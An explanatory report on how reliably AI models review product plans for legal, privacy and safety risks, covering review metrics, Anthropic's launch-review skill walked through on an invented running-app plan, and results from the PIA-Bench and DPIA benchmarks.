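# Using AI Models to Review Product Plans for Legal, Privacy and Safety Risks: Evidence on Reliability

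## What a product risk review is and how its reliability is measured

In a product risk review, a company checks a planned product or feature for legal, privacy, security and user-safety problems before launch. Reviewers work mainly from the product plan, which describes what the team wants to build, for whom and with what data. Many companies call this plan a product requirements document (PRD).

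Large companies review many product plans. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI now makes the first pass and human experts check it. Judging how good that first pass is requires knowing what a review should catch and how to tell whether it did.

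A risk reviewer reads a description of a product that does not exist yet and has to work out what people will do with it. This differs from content moderation, in which a platform decides what to do about posts that users have already made.

### Who reviews a plan and what they can decide

The product manager usually writes the plan and answers questions about it. A product lawyer works out which laws apply. Privacy specialists check what personal data the product collects, who sees it and how long the company keeps it. Security engineers look for openings that an attacker could use. Trust and safety staff, who work to prevent users from being harmed through the product (by harassment, fraud, stalking or child exploitation), ask what a malicious user would do with the feature. *Implementing Safety by Design*, a chapter from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, adds researchers and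 public policy staff. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, would also include executives, and its *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures* advises companies to consult people already harmed by online abuse.

These people do not all have equal authority. According to TSPA, safety staff at companies with a regular but not yet mature process join product reviews but may not have a veto. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which legal or compliance teams decide and engineers carry out the decision, with rework when the two are not aligned. Meta places privacy teams inside its product groups and has a legal team advise during the review. When Meta's internal requirements do not cover a new product, senior specialists make the critical decisions, which become requirements for later reviews. Passing a plan or a single finding up to a specialist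 is called an escalation.

Reviewers also read material related to the plan. For example, an AI legal reviewer following skills.sh's *launch-review*, a published set of instructions, collects the product requirements document (PRD), related documents and, if it has access to the team's task tracker, the ticket and its comments.

The most explicit public account of the steps comes from privacy law. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a structured report on how a system could harm people's privacy and what the organisation will do about it. The version set out in European Union law is called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft template for these reports, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). According to EDPB's *Enhancing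 compliance and consistency* (2026), organisations need not use the template, but it shows the order of work. The organisation first describes the data, the purposes and each stage of handling. It gives a legal basis and argues that the processing is necessary and proportionate. Then it lists threats, including those that arise when the product works as designed and those from accidents, malfunctions and attacks, and rates each risk for likelihood and severity. It adds safeguards, rates the remaining risk, and records the advice of its data protection officer, the in-house adviser on privacy law, if it has one.

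The EDPB form then allows four decisions. The organisation can reject the plan, approve it, approve it on conditions that the team must meet first, or take it to the regulator. It goes to the regulator when the remaining risk is high and it does not want to give up the plan, or when national law requires it. Safety reviews outside data protection law have no fixed set of outcomes. In TSPA's description, they end with a mitigation plan, a list of changes that should reduce the risk.

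### Breaches of law, lawful harms and abuse by other users

Some of the problems a reviewer reports are violations of existing law. Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing ads. *Does Meta Care About User Safety* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC, cites this as a discriminatory effect that the company should have assessed before deployment. US law has forbidden racial discrimination in housing ads since 1968, so a lawyer could have identified the problem from the plan and the statute alone.

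A product can harm people's privacy even where the law is silent or unclear. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also describe how the Meta AI chatbot service published people's queries on a public feed, often without the users realising it. The queries included questions about a skin rash, a romantic relationship and a court case. Whether that broke any law would depend on what the users had agreed to, but the exposure would be the same either way. The UK privacy regulator's guidance, ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA*, defines risk by the potential for significant physical, material or non-material harm to people, so a reviewer who checks only whether a product is legal has not assessed that risk.

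Abuse by other users is harder to see in a plan, because the product can work exactly as its designers intended. For example, a violent partner can use a family location-sharing feature to follow someone. The Next Web's *‘Safety by design’ features can reduce stalking and domestic violence* (2021) reports that perpetrators of domestic violence frequently use phones and online services to coerce and control their victims. A consent screen may not help much, because its designer assumes that one person controls each phone. In *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*, survivors of partner abuse describe how abusers coerced them into handing over access to their devices. In a talk published by InfoQ, a GitHub speaker described the company's habit of asking how someone could use each feature to cause harm.

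Product teams do not naturally ask that question. When Lee and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners about an early version of their privacy tool, one said they "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad", and another was aware of privacy risks only where legal compliance came up. The sample is small, but these remarks suggest where human reviewers may miss risks that an AI reviewer could catch.

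### The duties to assess

Four laws account for many of the written assessments that exist.

- Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) obliges organisations to assess the impact of data processing before they begin it, where it is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.
- Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002 binds federal agencies, not companies. As Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *PIA-Bench*, explain, agencies must conduct and publish PIAs for systems that collect personal information.
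- Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and also before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Section 9 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal content, and to do so again before any significant change to design or operation. A new service has three months from launch for its first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*.

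A regulator can also impose reviews on a single company, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with Meta.

Outsiders can read the assessments that US agencies write under section 208, but on the European form an organisation can state that it will not publish its assessment. Researchers who want expert assessments to test an AI reviewer against can therefore get them much more easily for government systems than for unreleased consumer products.

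### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose experts agree that a plan carries 10 risks. An AI reviewer reads the plan and reports 12 findings. Six findings each match a different risk on the experts' list, and the other six match none.

The four risks that the AI reviewer did not report are misses, or false negatives. The six findings that match nothing are false alarms, or false positives. Precision is the share of the findings that are real risks, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the real risks that the review reported: 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

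F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, whereas a reviewer could game the ordinary average. For the reviewer that found six risks, both measures are 0.55. A reviewer that reports only one obvious, correct risk has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, so its ordinary average is also 0.55, but its F1 is 0.18. A reviewer that reports 100 findings in order to cover all 10 risks has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1.00, which also gives an F1 of 0.18.

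To score reliability, someone has to decide whether findings such as "users may not know how to correct their records" and "no clear process for redress" describe the same risk. Zheng and colleagues use a second language model (an LLM judge) to decide this, and a lenient judge will produce better scores than a strict one from identical findings.

All three measures also count every risk equally. A review that catches nine trivial problems but misses a tenth that lets adults contact children has a recall of 0.90. Under the EDPB template, by contrast, a risk can be unacceptable because of its severity alone, however unlikely the event is.

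### Agreement beyond chance

Precision and recall can only be calculated against a list of right answers. Often there are only several people's opinions, and then reviewers measure how far those people agree. Raw agreement can be very misleading when most plans go through, because two people will often agree by chance. Suppose two lawyers review the same 100 plans and each escalates 10, with five plans escalated by both. They differ on 10 plans and agree on 90. Two people who each escalated 10 plans at random would still agree on about 82.

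Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most agreement above chance that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The lawyers' agreement was slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect.

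Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two lawyers it is 0.45, almost the same. Its advantage is that it also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales, where severity ratings of 4 and 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.80.

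Agreement among human experts is the natural standard for judging an AI reviewer. If two lawyers have an agreement score of only 0.44 with each other, a model that scores 0.44 with either of them agrees about as well as a second lawyer would. The model could still be wrong, because it and both lawyers may overlook the same problem.

### Why nobody has the full list of real risks

To score a review, researchers need a reference assessment, which is an expert judgement they treat as correct. Every reference assessment is doubtful to some degree, partly because another expert might have written a different one. Researchers have measured such disagreement among lawyers.

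What happens later also does not establish whether a review was right. Most risks never materialise, and a good review makes them less likely to. If a reviewer warns that strangers could use a feature to track people, and the team then adds an alert that prevents it, the warning will look needless afterwards. If nobody warns and nothing happens, the team may just have been lucky. TSPA attributes this problem to a missing counterfactual, because nobody observes what would have happened without the preventive step. TSPA also says in the same chapter that the field has no standardised metrics.

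The most awkward problem in measuring reliability is how to account for risks that nobody documented. Zheng and colleagues score models against the risks that the agencies documented, which is reasonable and about the only approach that scales. But if a model finds a real danger that the agency overlooked, that finding counts as a false alarm, and a danger that both overlooked doesn't affect the score.

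In the earlier example of a plan with 10 known risks, suppose three of the six "false alarms" were real risks that the experts had missed, and both the experts and the AI reviewer missed five more. The plan then had 18 risks, of which the AI reviewer found nine. Its true precision was 0.75, not 0.50, and its true recall was 0.50, not 0.60. The experts' incomplete list made the reviewer look more prone to false alarms than it was, and also more thorough. With real plans, nobody knows how many "false alarms" were real risks or how many risks everyone missed, so nobody can make this correction.

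The size of the error depends on how carefully the reference was prepared, and even assessments required by law can be careless. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round of platforms' assessments under that law largely failed to give enough consideration to platform design as a source of risk, and were vague about data, metrics and methods. An AI reviewer that matched those assessments perfectly would also give too little consideration to product design.

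Researchers can avoid a fixed list by asking experts to rate finished assessments, as Lee and colleagues did with 13 privacy experts. This is a better way to measure false alarms, because an expert can recognise a good point that they would not have thought of. It is less useful for finding misses, because raters mostly react to what is on the page. Recall is unknown unless they also study the plan and write their own list.

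### Who pays for each kind of error

When a review misses a risk, the people harmed first are outside the company. Someone whose partner tracks them through a location feature, for example, had no part in the review and will probably never learn that it took place. The company also has to pay fines and rebuild the product if the missed risk was a breach of law, but it may suffer only reputational damage, or none, if the risk was a lawful privacy harm or an opening for abuse. A company that tuned an AI reviewer to minimize its own losses would therefore have reason to tolerate more misses of these last two kinds than its users would.

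False alarms waste the time of people inside the company. The product manager loses time before launch, engineers build safeguards against risks that don't exist, and lawyers and privacy specialists spend hours dismissing warnings. If each of Meta's 1,800 monthly reviews went like the worked example, with six false alarms and four misses, specialists would face 10,800 false alarms a month while 7,200 known risks went unreported. The review volume is real, but the error rates are invented, and Meta's own may be far better or worse. Few teams could read that many false alarms carefully. They would start to skim and miss some of the real findings too.

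## How a language model reviews a product plan

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a skill called *launch-review* for reviewing product plans with AI. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that a model loads when a task needs them. According to *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), the Italian page of Anthropic's launch announcement, the company released a plugin (a bundle of skills) for product lawyers in May 2026, along with eleven plugins for other legal work. The files, including *launch-review*, are open source on GitHub and written mostly in plain English, so anyone can read what the model should check and in what order.

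### The calibration table

Before the model reviews a plan, it loads a profile of the company. The most important part of the profile is the calibration table, which lists the kinds of findings that block a launch, the kinds that need work before launch, and the kinds that a review should only note. If the company has not filled in its profile, the model has to stop.

The table helps to prevent false alarms. In Anthropic's example, collecting new data at a company means doing a PIA and launching one or two days later, so the model should not write that a feature "might require a full DPIA and regulatory consultation". How serious a problem is also depends on the business. Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Product Practice Setup*, an independent adaptation of Anthropic's files, gives the example of a problem that would block a launch at a financial technology company but would only need a note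 at an advertising technology company.

The first version of the table comes from a setup interview, which takes 10 to 20 minutes according to Anthropic. According to the plugin's guide, *Product Counsel Plugin*, the model also reads ten of the company's past launch reviews to learn what the company's lawyers block and what they allow. In the adaptation by Agnostic Skills for Legal, the model asks for a launch that the team blocked, one that looked scary but went ahead, and a question that product managers keep asking although it is almost never a problem. If the team has never dealt with an issue, the model marks that row as untested instead of guessing.

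Anthropic's guide to the plugin says of this table, "If it's wrong, every review is wrong." The table can be wrong even when the model has copied the company's past decisions perfectly. If no reviewer raised a certain risk in those ten reviews, the model cannot learn about it from them. A launch that went well through luck looks the same as one that was safe. The table also reflects the company's tolerance for risk rather than its users'.

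A person has to correct the table after a launch goes badly, because the model doesn't. Anthropic recommends repeating the setup when a company gets a new regulator, a new consent decree or a new general counsel. Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who created the plugins, advises people not to use them "out of the box". In Stanford Law School's *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*, he explains that they first need the company's own rules and principles.

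### An invented plan, from ticket to memo

The plan in this example is invented, and so are the company, its calibration table and the findings. The steps are those of *launch-review*.

A company plans to let friends see each other live on a map while they use its running app. The app accepts users from the age of 13, and all of them will get the new feature. The app will also offer "suggested routes from our mapping partner". The partner generates these routes with an AI model, but the plan does not mention that or how long the app will keep the location data.

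The company's calibration table has four rows that matter here:

| Kind of finding | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Location data goes to advertisers | Blocks the launch |
| A new vendor receives personal data | Needs a vendor review, about a week |
| The app collects a new kind of personal data | Needs a PIA, one or two days |
| The app finds a new use for data it already collects | Only noted |

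The last row comes from past reviews of harmless features, such as a weekly map that shows runners their own routes.

Besides the plan and the ticket, the model collects any separate design document, the marketing plan and the launch date. The ticket's comments often contain facts that are missing from the plan. In this case, an engineer has commented that the server will store every run so that friends can replay it later, a detail the model can find only if it has access to the tracker.

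**Saying what is launching.** Next, the model describes in plain words what the product does, who will use it, and what is new compared with features the company has already reviewed. It also notes any new data, vendors, marketing claims or jurisdictions. A mistake here can do a lot of damage, because the model will soon use what has changed to decide which parts of the review to skip.

**Looking for unlabelled AI.** Product teams don't always write "AI" in a plan, so Anthropic lists words that may indicate its use, including "personalized", "automated" and "suggested". The phrase "suggested routes" should therefore prompt the model to look closer and start a separate AI governance check. If the product manager had written "routes from our mapping partner", the phrase would have contained none of the listed words, and the model would have had to infer from context whether the feature used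 AI.

The model reviews the plan one risk category at a time. A company can supply its own list of categories. If it doesn't, the model uses eight defaults, each with a question and a condition for skipping it.

| Category and question | Skipped if | Result for the running app |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: does the launch conflict with a promise to customers? | Nothing changes for customers | Needs work: a help page promises that nobody sees a run until the runner posts it |
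| Privacy: is there new collection, a new purpose or new sharing? | No data changes | Friends see a runner's live position, and the vendor receives location data; the treatment depends on which row of the table the model applies |
| Security: are there new openings for attack, new stored data or new access patterns? | Only the interface changes | Needs work: people whom a runner removes as friends must lose access at once |
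| Intellectual property: is there outside code or content, or output that could infringe? | No new dependencies and no content from users | Needs work: confirm the licence for the vendor's map data |
| Third parties: is there a new vendor, partner or integration? | No new outside parties | Needs a vendor review |
| Regulation: does this touch a regulated sector, audience or jurisdiction? | Same users, sectors and jurisdictions as before | Rules on children's products, unless the model skips the category |
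| Marketing: do any claims need evidence? | No marketing | Needs work: the launch copy says that running with friends is "safer" |
| AI governance: does this use AI, and has the company registered and assessed that use? | The model found no AI earlier | Needs work: register the route suggestions and check whether the vendor may train its model on runners' data |

For each category, the model has to write down what it looked at, what it found, what must happen next and who will do it. It should research the rules for the product's sector, audience and jurisdictions before it rates how serious a finding is.

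Anthropic acknowledges that the eight categories suit business software best, and adds questions for eight sectors, such as health, finance and products for children. When a launch involves minors, the model should give the subject its own category so that it isn't overlooked within the regulation category. COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, applies mainly to services for children under 13, so an app that admits nobody under 13 may fall outside it. But the model should also consider state design codes for children's products, such as California's, which defines a child as anyone under 18.

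The model then rates each finding by looking it up in the calibration table. If the table marks that kind of finding as "only noted", the model notes it and does not hold up the launch. If the table calls for work, the model specifies the work and takes the time estimate from the table. A finding that usually blocks a launch goes to the person named in the company's escalation rules. If no row matches, the model treats the finding as novel and must leave the decision to a human.

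**Writing the memo.** The memo opens with one of four decisions: clear to ship, ship with conditions, blocked, or needs escalation. It then lists the findings by category, with skipped categories at the end, followed by tasks with owners and deadlines. The running app would probably get "ship with conditions", with conditions such as a vendor review, a corrected help page, and evidence for the word "safer".

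The model also writes a short comment for the ticket, listing the status, the conditions, and their deadlines and owners. The comment leaves out the legal reasoning because sharing the full memo widely could waive legal privilege, the protection that keeps lawyers' advice confidential. As a result, an engineer who reads only the ticket can't see or correct a mistaken assumption in the memo about how the feature works.

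### Where the review could miss a risk

With that many conditions, the memo on the running app would look thorough. It could still miss several of the most serious problems.

The default privacy question covers collection, purpose and sharing, but not how long the company keeps the data, so the model may miss that the plan gives no retention period. It may still notice the gap, because the engineer's comment is about stored runs and the security question covers stored data. The model should also start a separate privacy triage whenever a launch touches personal data, and a full PIA if the triage calls for one, which would be a natural place to ask about retention. But that step relies on a different plugin. If the company hasn't installed it and the model can't access the ticket, the only clue left is the absence of a retention period from the plan.

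A model could wrongly skip the regulation category. Showing a 13-year-old's live position to other people is very different from recording the 13-year-old's runs, but the plan literally meets the condition "same users, sectors and jurisdictions", because teenagers already use the app and the company is not entering a new sector or country. The separate questions about children should still come up, because the launch involves minors, but a model that has already decided the users are the same as before may not reach them. Anthropic requires a one-line reason for every skip, so a careful lawyer who reads the whole memo could see the reason and object.

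A lenient row in the calibration table is harder to catch, because the model would be following its instructions. Live sharing is, in a sense, a new use for data that the app already collects, and the company's table treats such uses as something to note. That was sensible for a weekly map that only the runner could see. If the model applies the same row to a live map that friends can see, it will report the plan's main privacy problem as a remark that requires no action. Broader rows mean that fewer findings count as novel. If this row had been narrower, the finding would have matched no row and gone to a human.

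Anthropic anticipated this mistake in another skill from the same plugin, *is-this-a-problem*, which is for quick questions from product managers. It lists phrases that should make the model suspicious. One is "We already do something similar", and the model should respond by asking what is actually different. *Launch-review* has no such list, although it does require the model to say what is new about the product. However, a lenient table makes the quick skill's answers lenient too. If a question matches a row that is usually only noted, the model tells the product manager in one line to ship it, and the instructions for that answer do not require a lawyer.

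A lenient calibration table could keep a plan from being reviewed at all. The plugin includes an agent that checks the task tracker daily for launches in the next 30 days that probably need legal review, and according to *Product Counsel Plugin*, the agent uses the table to pick them.

None of the eight default questions is about what one user could do to another, such as stalking. Suppose a runner's former partner is still on her friends list, uses the map to see which path she has taken, and waits for her at the end of it. No outsider has broken in, and she once agreed to share her location with him. A model may well identify this risk under privacy, as a danger of new sharing, or under security, as a problem of access. But it could also answer all eight questions correctly without mentioning it.

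The plugin's *Feature Risk Assessment* skill is a better place for such a risk. It examines a single problem in depth, and Anthropic expects about 10% of launches to need it. For each risk, the model describes what would have to happen, who would get hurt (users, the company or someone else), how likely and how bad it would be, and what protection is missing. The running app could qualify because minors will use it, but an adults-only version might not, even though adults could also use it to stalk former partners. The skill's examples of severity are mostly about the company. They give a high rating to a regulatory fine, a class action and bad press, and a low one to an angry tweet that reflects no actual harm.

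A company can fix much of this by replacing the default categories with its own and adding one for abuse by other users, though someone at the company first has to notice that this category is missing.

### The safeguards and the errors they target

Language models sometimes invent legal citations or get real ones wrong, so *Launch-review* has the model label each citation. If a citation comes from a legal research tool, the label names the tool. If it comes from the model's memory, the label shows how much checking it needs. Famous, stable laws get "settled", while agency guidance, enforcement actions, thresholds and recent amendments get "verify". References to an exact subsection or page get a stronger warning because they are the most likely to be fabricated. The rules of app stores and other platforms never get "settled" because they change without notice. Anthropic grades the labels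 because it thinks readers who are told to verify every citation will end up verifying none.

The labels are weak because they rely on the model's own recall of the law. If the model misremembers a law with high confidence, the "settled" label will lead the lawyer to focus on other points, although the memo does end with a general warning that nobody has verified the citations. The labels also don't help when the model omits a relevant law, such as California's design code.

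A related rule is meant to stop the model from hiding gaps in its legal research. Suppose it searches a legal database for rules on live location sharing by teenagers and gets one result. It could easily fill in the rest from memory, and the reader could not tell which parts came from the database. Under *launch-review*, it must report how little it found and stop. It then offers to broaden the search, try another tool, search the web and label the results with a warning, or leave the point marked as unverified. A lawyer decides whether less reliable sources are acceptable. The rule applies to legal sources, and *launch-review* has no equally strict rule for facts missing from the plan, such as the retention period.

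The check for non-lawyers is meant to keep a product manager from treating the memo as permission to launch. Before reporting to a non-lawyer that a product can ship, with or without conditions, the model prompts them to confirm that they have reviewed the launch with an attorney. Without an explicit yes, it instead writes a one-page brief for the attorney with the findings, the open questions and three things to ask. The check doesn't apply when the model finds that a launch is blocked or needs escalation, because neither result lets the product go ahead.

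However, the model cannot verify what the product manager tells it. The brief is also based on the model's own findings, so if the model has skipped the regulation category for the running app, an attorney who reads only the brief will see no regulatory problem. The check gives a lawyer the chance to catch what the model missed, but only if the lawyer also reads the plan.

Anthropic states in the skill that it "doesn't approve the launch" and only informs the approval, which is meant to keep the responsibility with people. Anthropic also describes everything its legal plugins produce as a draft for an attorney to review, and Pike told Stanford Law School that the guardrails "don't replace the lawyer, they route to one". The wording of the results slightly undermines this. "Clear to ship" sounds like an approval, and it appears on the ticket as a green status, where people who have never read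 the skill will see it without the memo.

### Free prompting and retrieval of past incidents

The simplest alternative to a checklist is free prompting, in which a reviewer gives the model the plan and asks what could go wrong. No categories steer the answer, so for the running app the model might well list stalking first. But the prompt leaves out the company's promises to customers and its earlier decisions unless someone adds them, and it doesn't require the model to check map licences or report what it left out. It's also unclear how long the list should be. Zheng and colleagues had models produce ranked lists of privacy risks and scored the lists at three, five and ten entries. Lee and colleagues built a more structured tool, whose report covers the product's use cases, then its risks, then mitigations.

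Another design searches a collection of past incidents for cases that resemble the plan, and the model reads those cases alongside it. For live location sharing, the search might return cases of people who tracked a partner by phone, and the model could consider whether the new feature would allow the same thing. This works only if someone has recorded the harm and the search finds the similar case. A search for incidents involving running apps could easily miss a stalking case that involved a family safety app. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's plugin is the part of *Feature Risk Assessment* where the model considers whether another company has done something similar and what happened. Anthropic warns against relying too much on the answer, because one company may have got away with something that the next one will not.

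A company could combine all three designs, for example by asking an open question, then running the checklist, then searching for incidents. That would probably reduce misses but also give people more findings to read.

### Whether instructions like these help

The published instructions show how Anthropic designed the review, but they include no figures on how many risks a model catches when it follows them. Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, the repository's guide for contributors, lists checks of file formats and tool permissions to run before submitting a change, but a skill could pass them all and still lead a model to overlook stalking in every plan.

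*SkillsBench* (2026) compares how agents perform on the same tasks with and without a skill, in eight fields that demand expertise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that focused skills of moderate length improved results by 18.8 percentage points, while exhaustive ones made them 2.9 points worse. Agents did worse with skills than without on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points, occurred where the model was already good at the task and the skill gave it conflicting guidance. Similarly, in a risk review, a model that would have named stalking immediately in reply to an open question might leave it out while working through eight categories made for business software. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving the same plans to the same model with and without the skill.

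The average gains may also be higher than users would see in practice. *Skill Coverage* (2026) explains that the benchmark drew its skills from the top quarter of a larger pool, ranked by quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all such evidence comes from tests in which someone picked the right skill for the task in advance, whereas in practice an agent chooses from the skills its user has installed. With Anthropic's plugin, for example, a product manager who casually asks whether live location sharing is a problem could get the one-minute answer when the plan needed the full review.

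How closely a model follows a long set of instructions is also uncertain. *Skill Coverage* uses an LLM judge to determine whether agents do what a skill describes or violate it, across 87 tasks and 202 skills. For *launch-review*, instruction-following would be fairly easy to test, because anyone can see whether a memo labels its citations and gives a reason for each skip. Testing whether the memo contains the right risks is much harder. SkillsBench can score its tasks with a program, but experts would first have to decide whether a review of the running app should mention stalking.

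## Tests against privacy assessments written by government agencies

US federal agencies publish their privacy impact assessments (PIAs), so researchers can give a model the description of a real system and compare the risks it reports with those the agency documented. Zheng and colleagues published the first open benchmark of this kind, PIA-Bench, in September 2026. The best of the five models they tested found about four in ten of the documented risks. The models were fairly good at identifying the risk that someone might break into a system or read records without permission, but they almost never identified the risk that people might be unable to see or correct the records an agency keeps about them.

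### How PIA-Bench works

Zheng and colleagues collected 499 privacy impact assessments from five agencies. Most were unsuitable because the agency discussed risks throughout the document, so a model given the system description would also see the answers. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to pick out the documents whose risk analysis could be separated from the description. Only 73 qualified, including 45 from the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and 25 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. None of the 200 from the Department of Health and Human Services qualified. The selected assessments cover systems for purposes such as food assistance, farm loans, complaints, payroll and dam monitoring.

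GPT-5.4 then marked every passage in which an agency states a privacy risk or a mitigation. A safeguard counts as a mitigation only if the agency presents it as a response to a risk, so a sentence that only mentions encryption doesn't qualify. The model found 451 risks and 831 mitigations, about six and eleven per assessment. These passages serve as the reference assessment.

The models worked only from the description, which was arranged under eight headings: context, purpose, legal basis, types of information, operations, recipients, retention and assets. Each model wrote ranked lists of up to ten risks and up to ten mitigations, with a reason and supporting evidence for each entry. The researchers instructed the models to be comprehensive but to stop when they ran out of real risks. A second version of the prompt added step-by-step reasoning, in which the model worked out what data the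 system holds and about whom, then who can access the data and where it goes, and then what could go wrong for the people the data describes. The researchers ran every model three times with each prompt.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, compared the lists with the agency's. It paired a finding with a documented risk only if both concerned the same privacy problem and the same kind of data or data flow. For example, if an agency had warned that outdated income records could lead to wrong benefit decisions, a finding about errors in staff payroll would not match. Each finding could match only one risk, and the judge had to count doubtful cases as non-matches.

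Some risks are so common that a model could name them without reading the description. To estimate how well a model could score this way, the researchers took the real assessment of a different, randomly chosen system and scored it as if a model had written it. That score is the baseline in the table.

### What the models found

These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Precision, risks | Recall, risks | F1, risks | F1, mitigations |
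|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Baseline (another system's assessment) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest F1. (The harmonic mean of 0.44 and 0.42 is actually 0.43. The published figure is lower because the researchers calculated F1 for each document and then took the average.)

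For a system with six documented risks, which is about the average, this model's review would contain around six findings. Two or three would match risks in the agency's assessment, and about three would not. The review would miss three or four of the agency's risks, with no indication of which ones. To find them, a reader would have to review the system again, which is the work the model's review was supposed to save.

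Llama-3.1-8B found slightly more of the risks but raised more false alarms. A company mainly worried about missed risks might reasonably prefer it despite its lower F1. In contrast, over half of Qwen2.5-14B's findings were right, but it missed almost three quarters of the risks.

Step-by-step reasoning raised F1 on risks by up to 0.08, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-14B and the DeepSeek model. The length of the list mattered more. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 on risks was 0.40 for the full list, 0.35 for the top five entries and 0.27 for the top three. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since three entries can't cover six risks, but it means that anyone who reads only the top of a long review could miss risks listed further down.

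### Why the models missed risks to people's rights

To find out which risks the models missed, Zheng and colleagues took the 181 risks that fitted a single topic and pooled the results of all models, prompts and runs. The models missed 30.5% of the risks in the most common topic, security compromise and unauthorised access, and 91.2% of those involving barriers to access, correction, challenge or redress. For comparison, average recall across all models and prompts was about 0.33, meaning that the models missed about two thirds of the risks.

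A farm loan agency might turn down a farmer because her record includes someone else's debt. The redress risk is that she can't find out why, or can't get the record corrected. This harm involves no data theft, and encryption would not prevent it. In a consumer product, the equivalent could be an automated fraud check that locks people out of their accounts and gives them nobody to appeal to.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini may have done better on redress than the pooled figure suggests. About 63 of the 181 risks were about security, which leaves fewer than 120 for all the other topics, and running the same few risks through the models 30 times doesn't enlarge the sample. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

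Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap as one between widely defined security problems, which models know well, and harms that arise further downstream. That is plausible, but the test itself may also have contributed. Its step-by-step prompt told models to consider who can access the data and where it flows, which leads naturally to leaks and break-ins, but not what a person can do about a wrong record. The models were in effect answering an open question, without the checklist that agency staff work through. USDA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* form, for instance, has separate sections on notice, data retention, information sharing and redress.

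The description may also have been incomplete. None of its eight headings covers notice or redress, and GPT-5.4 had to label any section that fitted no heading as "none". A section that only explained how people can correct their records therefore probably never reached the models.

This is only a partial excuse, because a good reviewer notices when a description leaves out something important, and product plans often leave out appeals and corrections. But it does suggest that asking about redress explicitly would be an easy fix. The default privacy question in Anthropic's *launch-review* does not ask about it either.

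### What happened when a prompt listed the required topics

A test based on European law gives some idea of how much explicit questions help. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, write data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for theoretical cases. They ran each of four prompts 20 times per model, producing 400 assessments. One prompt let the model decide which sections a DPIA needs. Another quoted the relevant part of Article 35, and the most detailed one listed 21 required items, such as the retention period and the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards).

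The researchers then checked each model's output against a list of required contents they had compiled from two published templates. The models always identified risks, the categories of data and people involved, and technical safeguards, but they often left out people's rights over their data, limits on storage, data minimisation and residual risk. For most models, the 21-item prompt produced the most complete assessments. It also made them more consistent between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.77 for consistency with this prompt, compared with 0.51 with only the text of Article 35.

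So listing the topics improves coverage. Bücheler and colleagues scored completeness, however, so their results don't show whether it also helps a model find the right risks. A model could get credit for including a section on residual risk even if its estimate of that risk was wrong.

Their results also make it less likely that the weakness on redress is specific to PIA-Bench. The law, the scoring and three of the five models were different, but people's rights were again among the things models left out. Bücheler and colleagues mention in passing a possible reason, taken from Korff: companies are used to assessing risks to themselves, while a DPIA is about risks to individuals. If models learned what a risk assessment looks like largely from corporate documents, they may have picked up the same habit, though nobody has tested this.

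### Why mitigations were easier

In PIA-Bench, every model scored at least as well on mitigations as on risks, with either prompt. The average F1 was 0.36 for mitigations and 0.32 for risks. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a reviewer to have to identify a risk before suggesting how to mitigate it.

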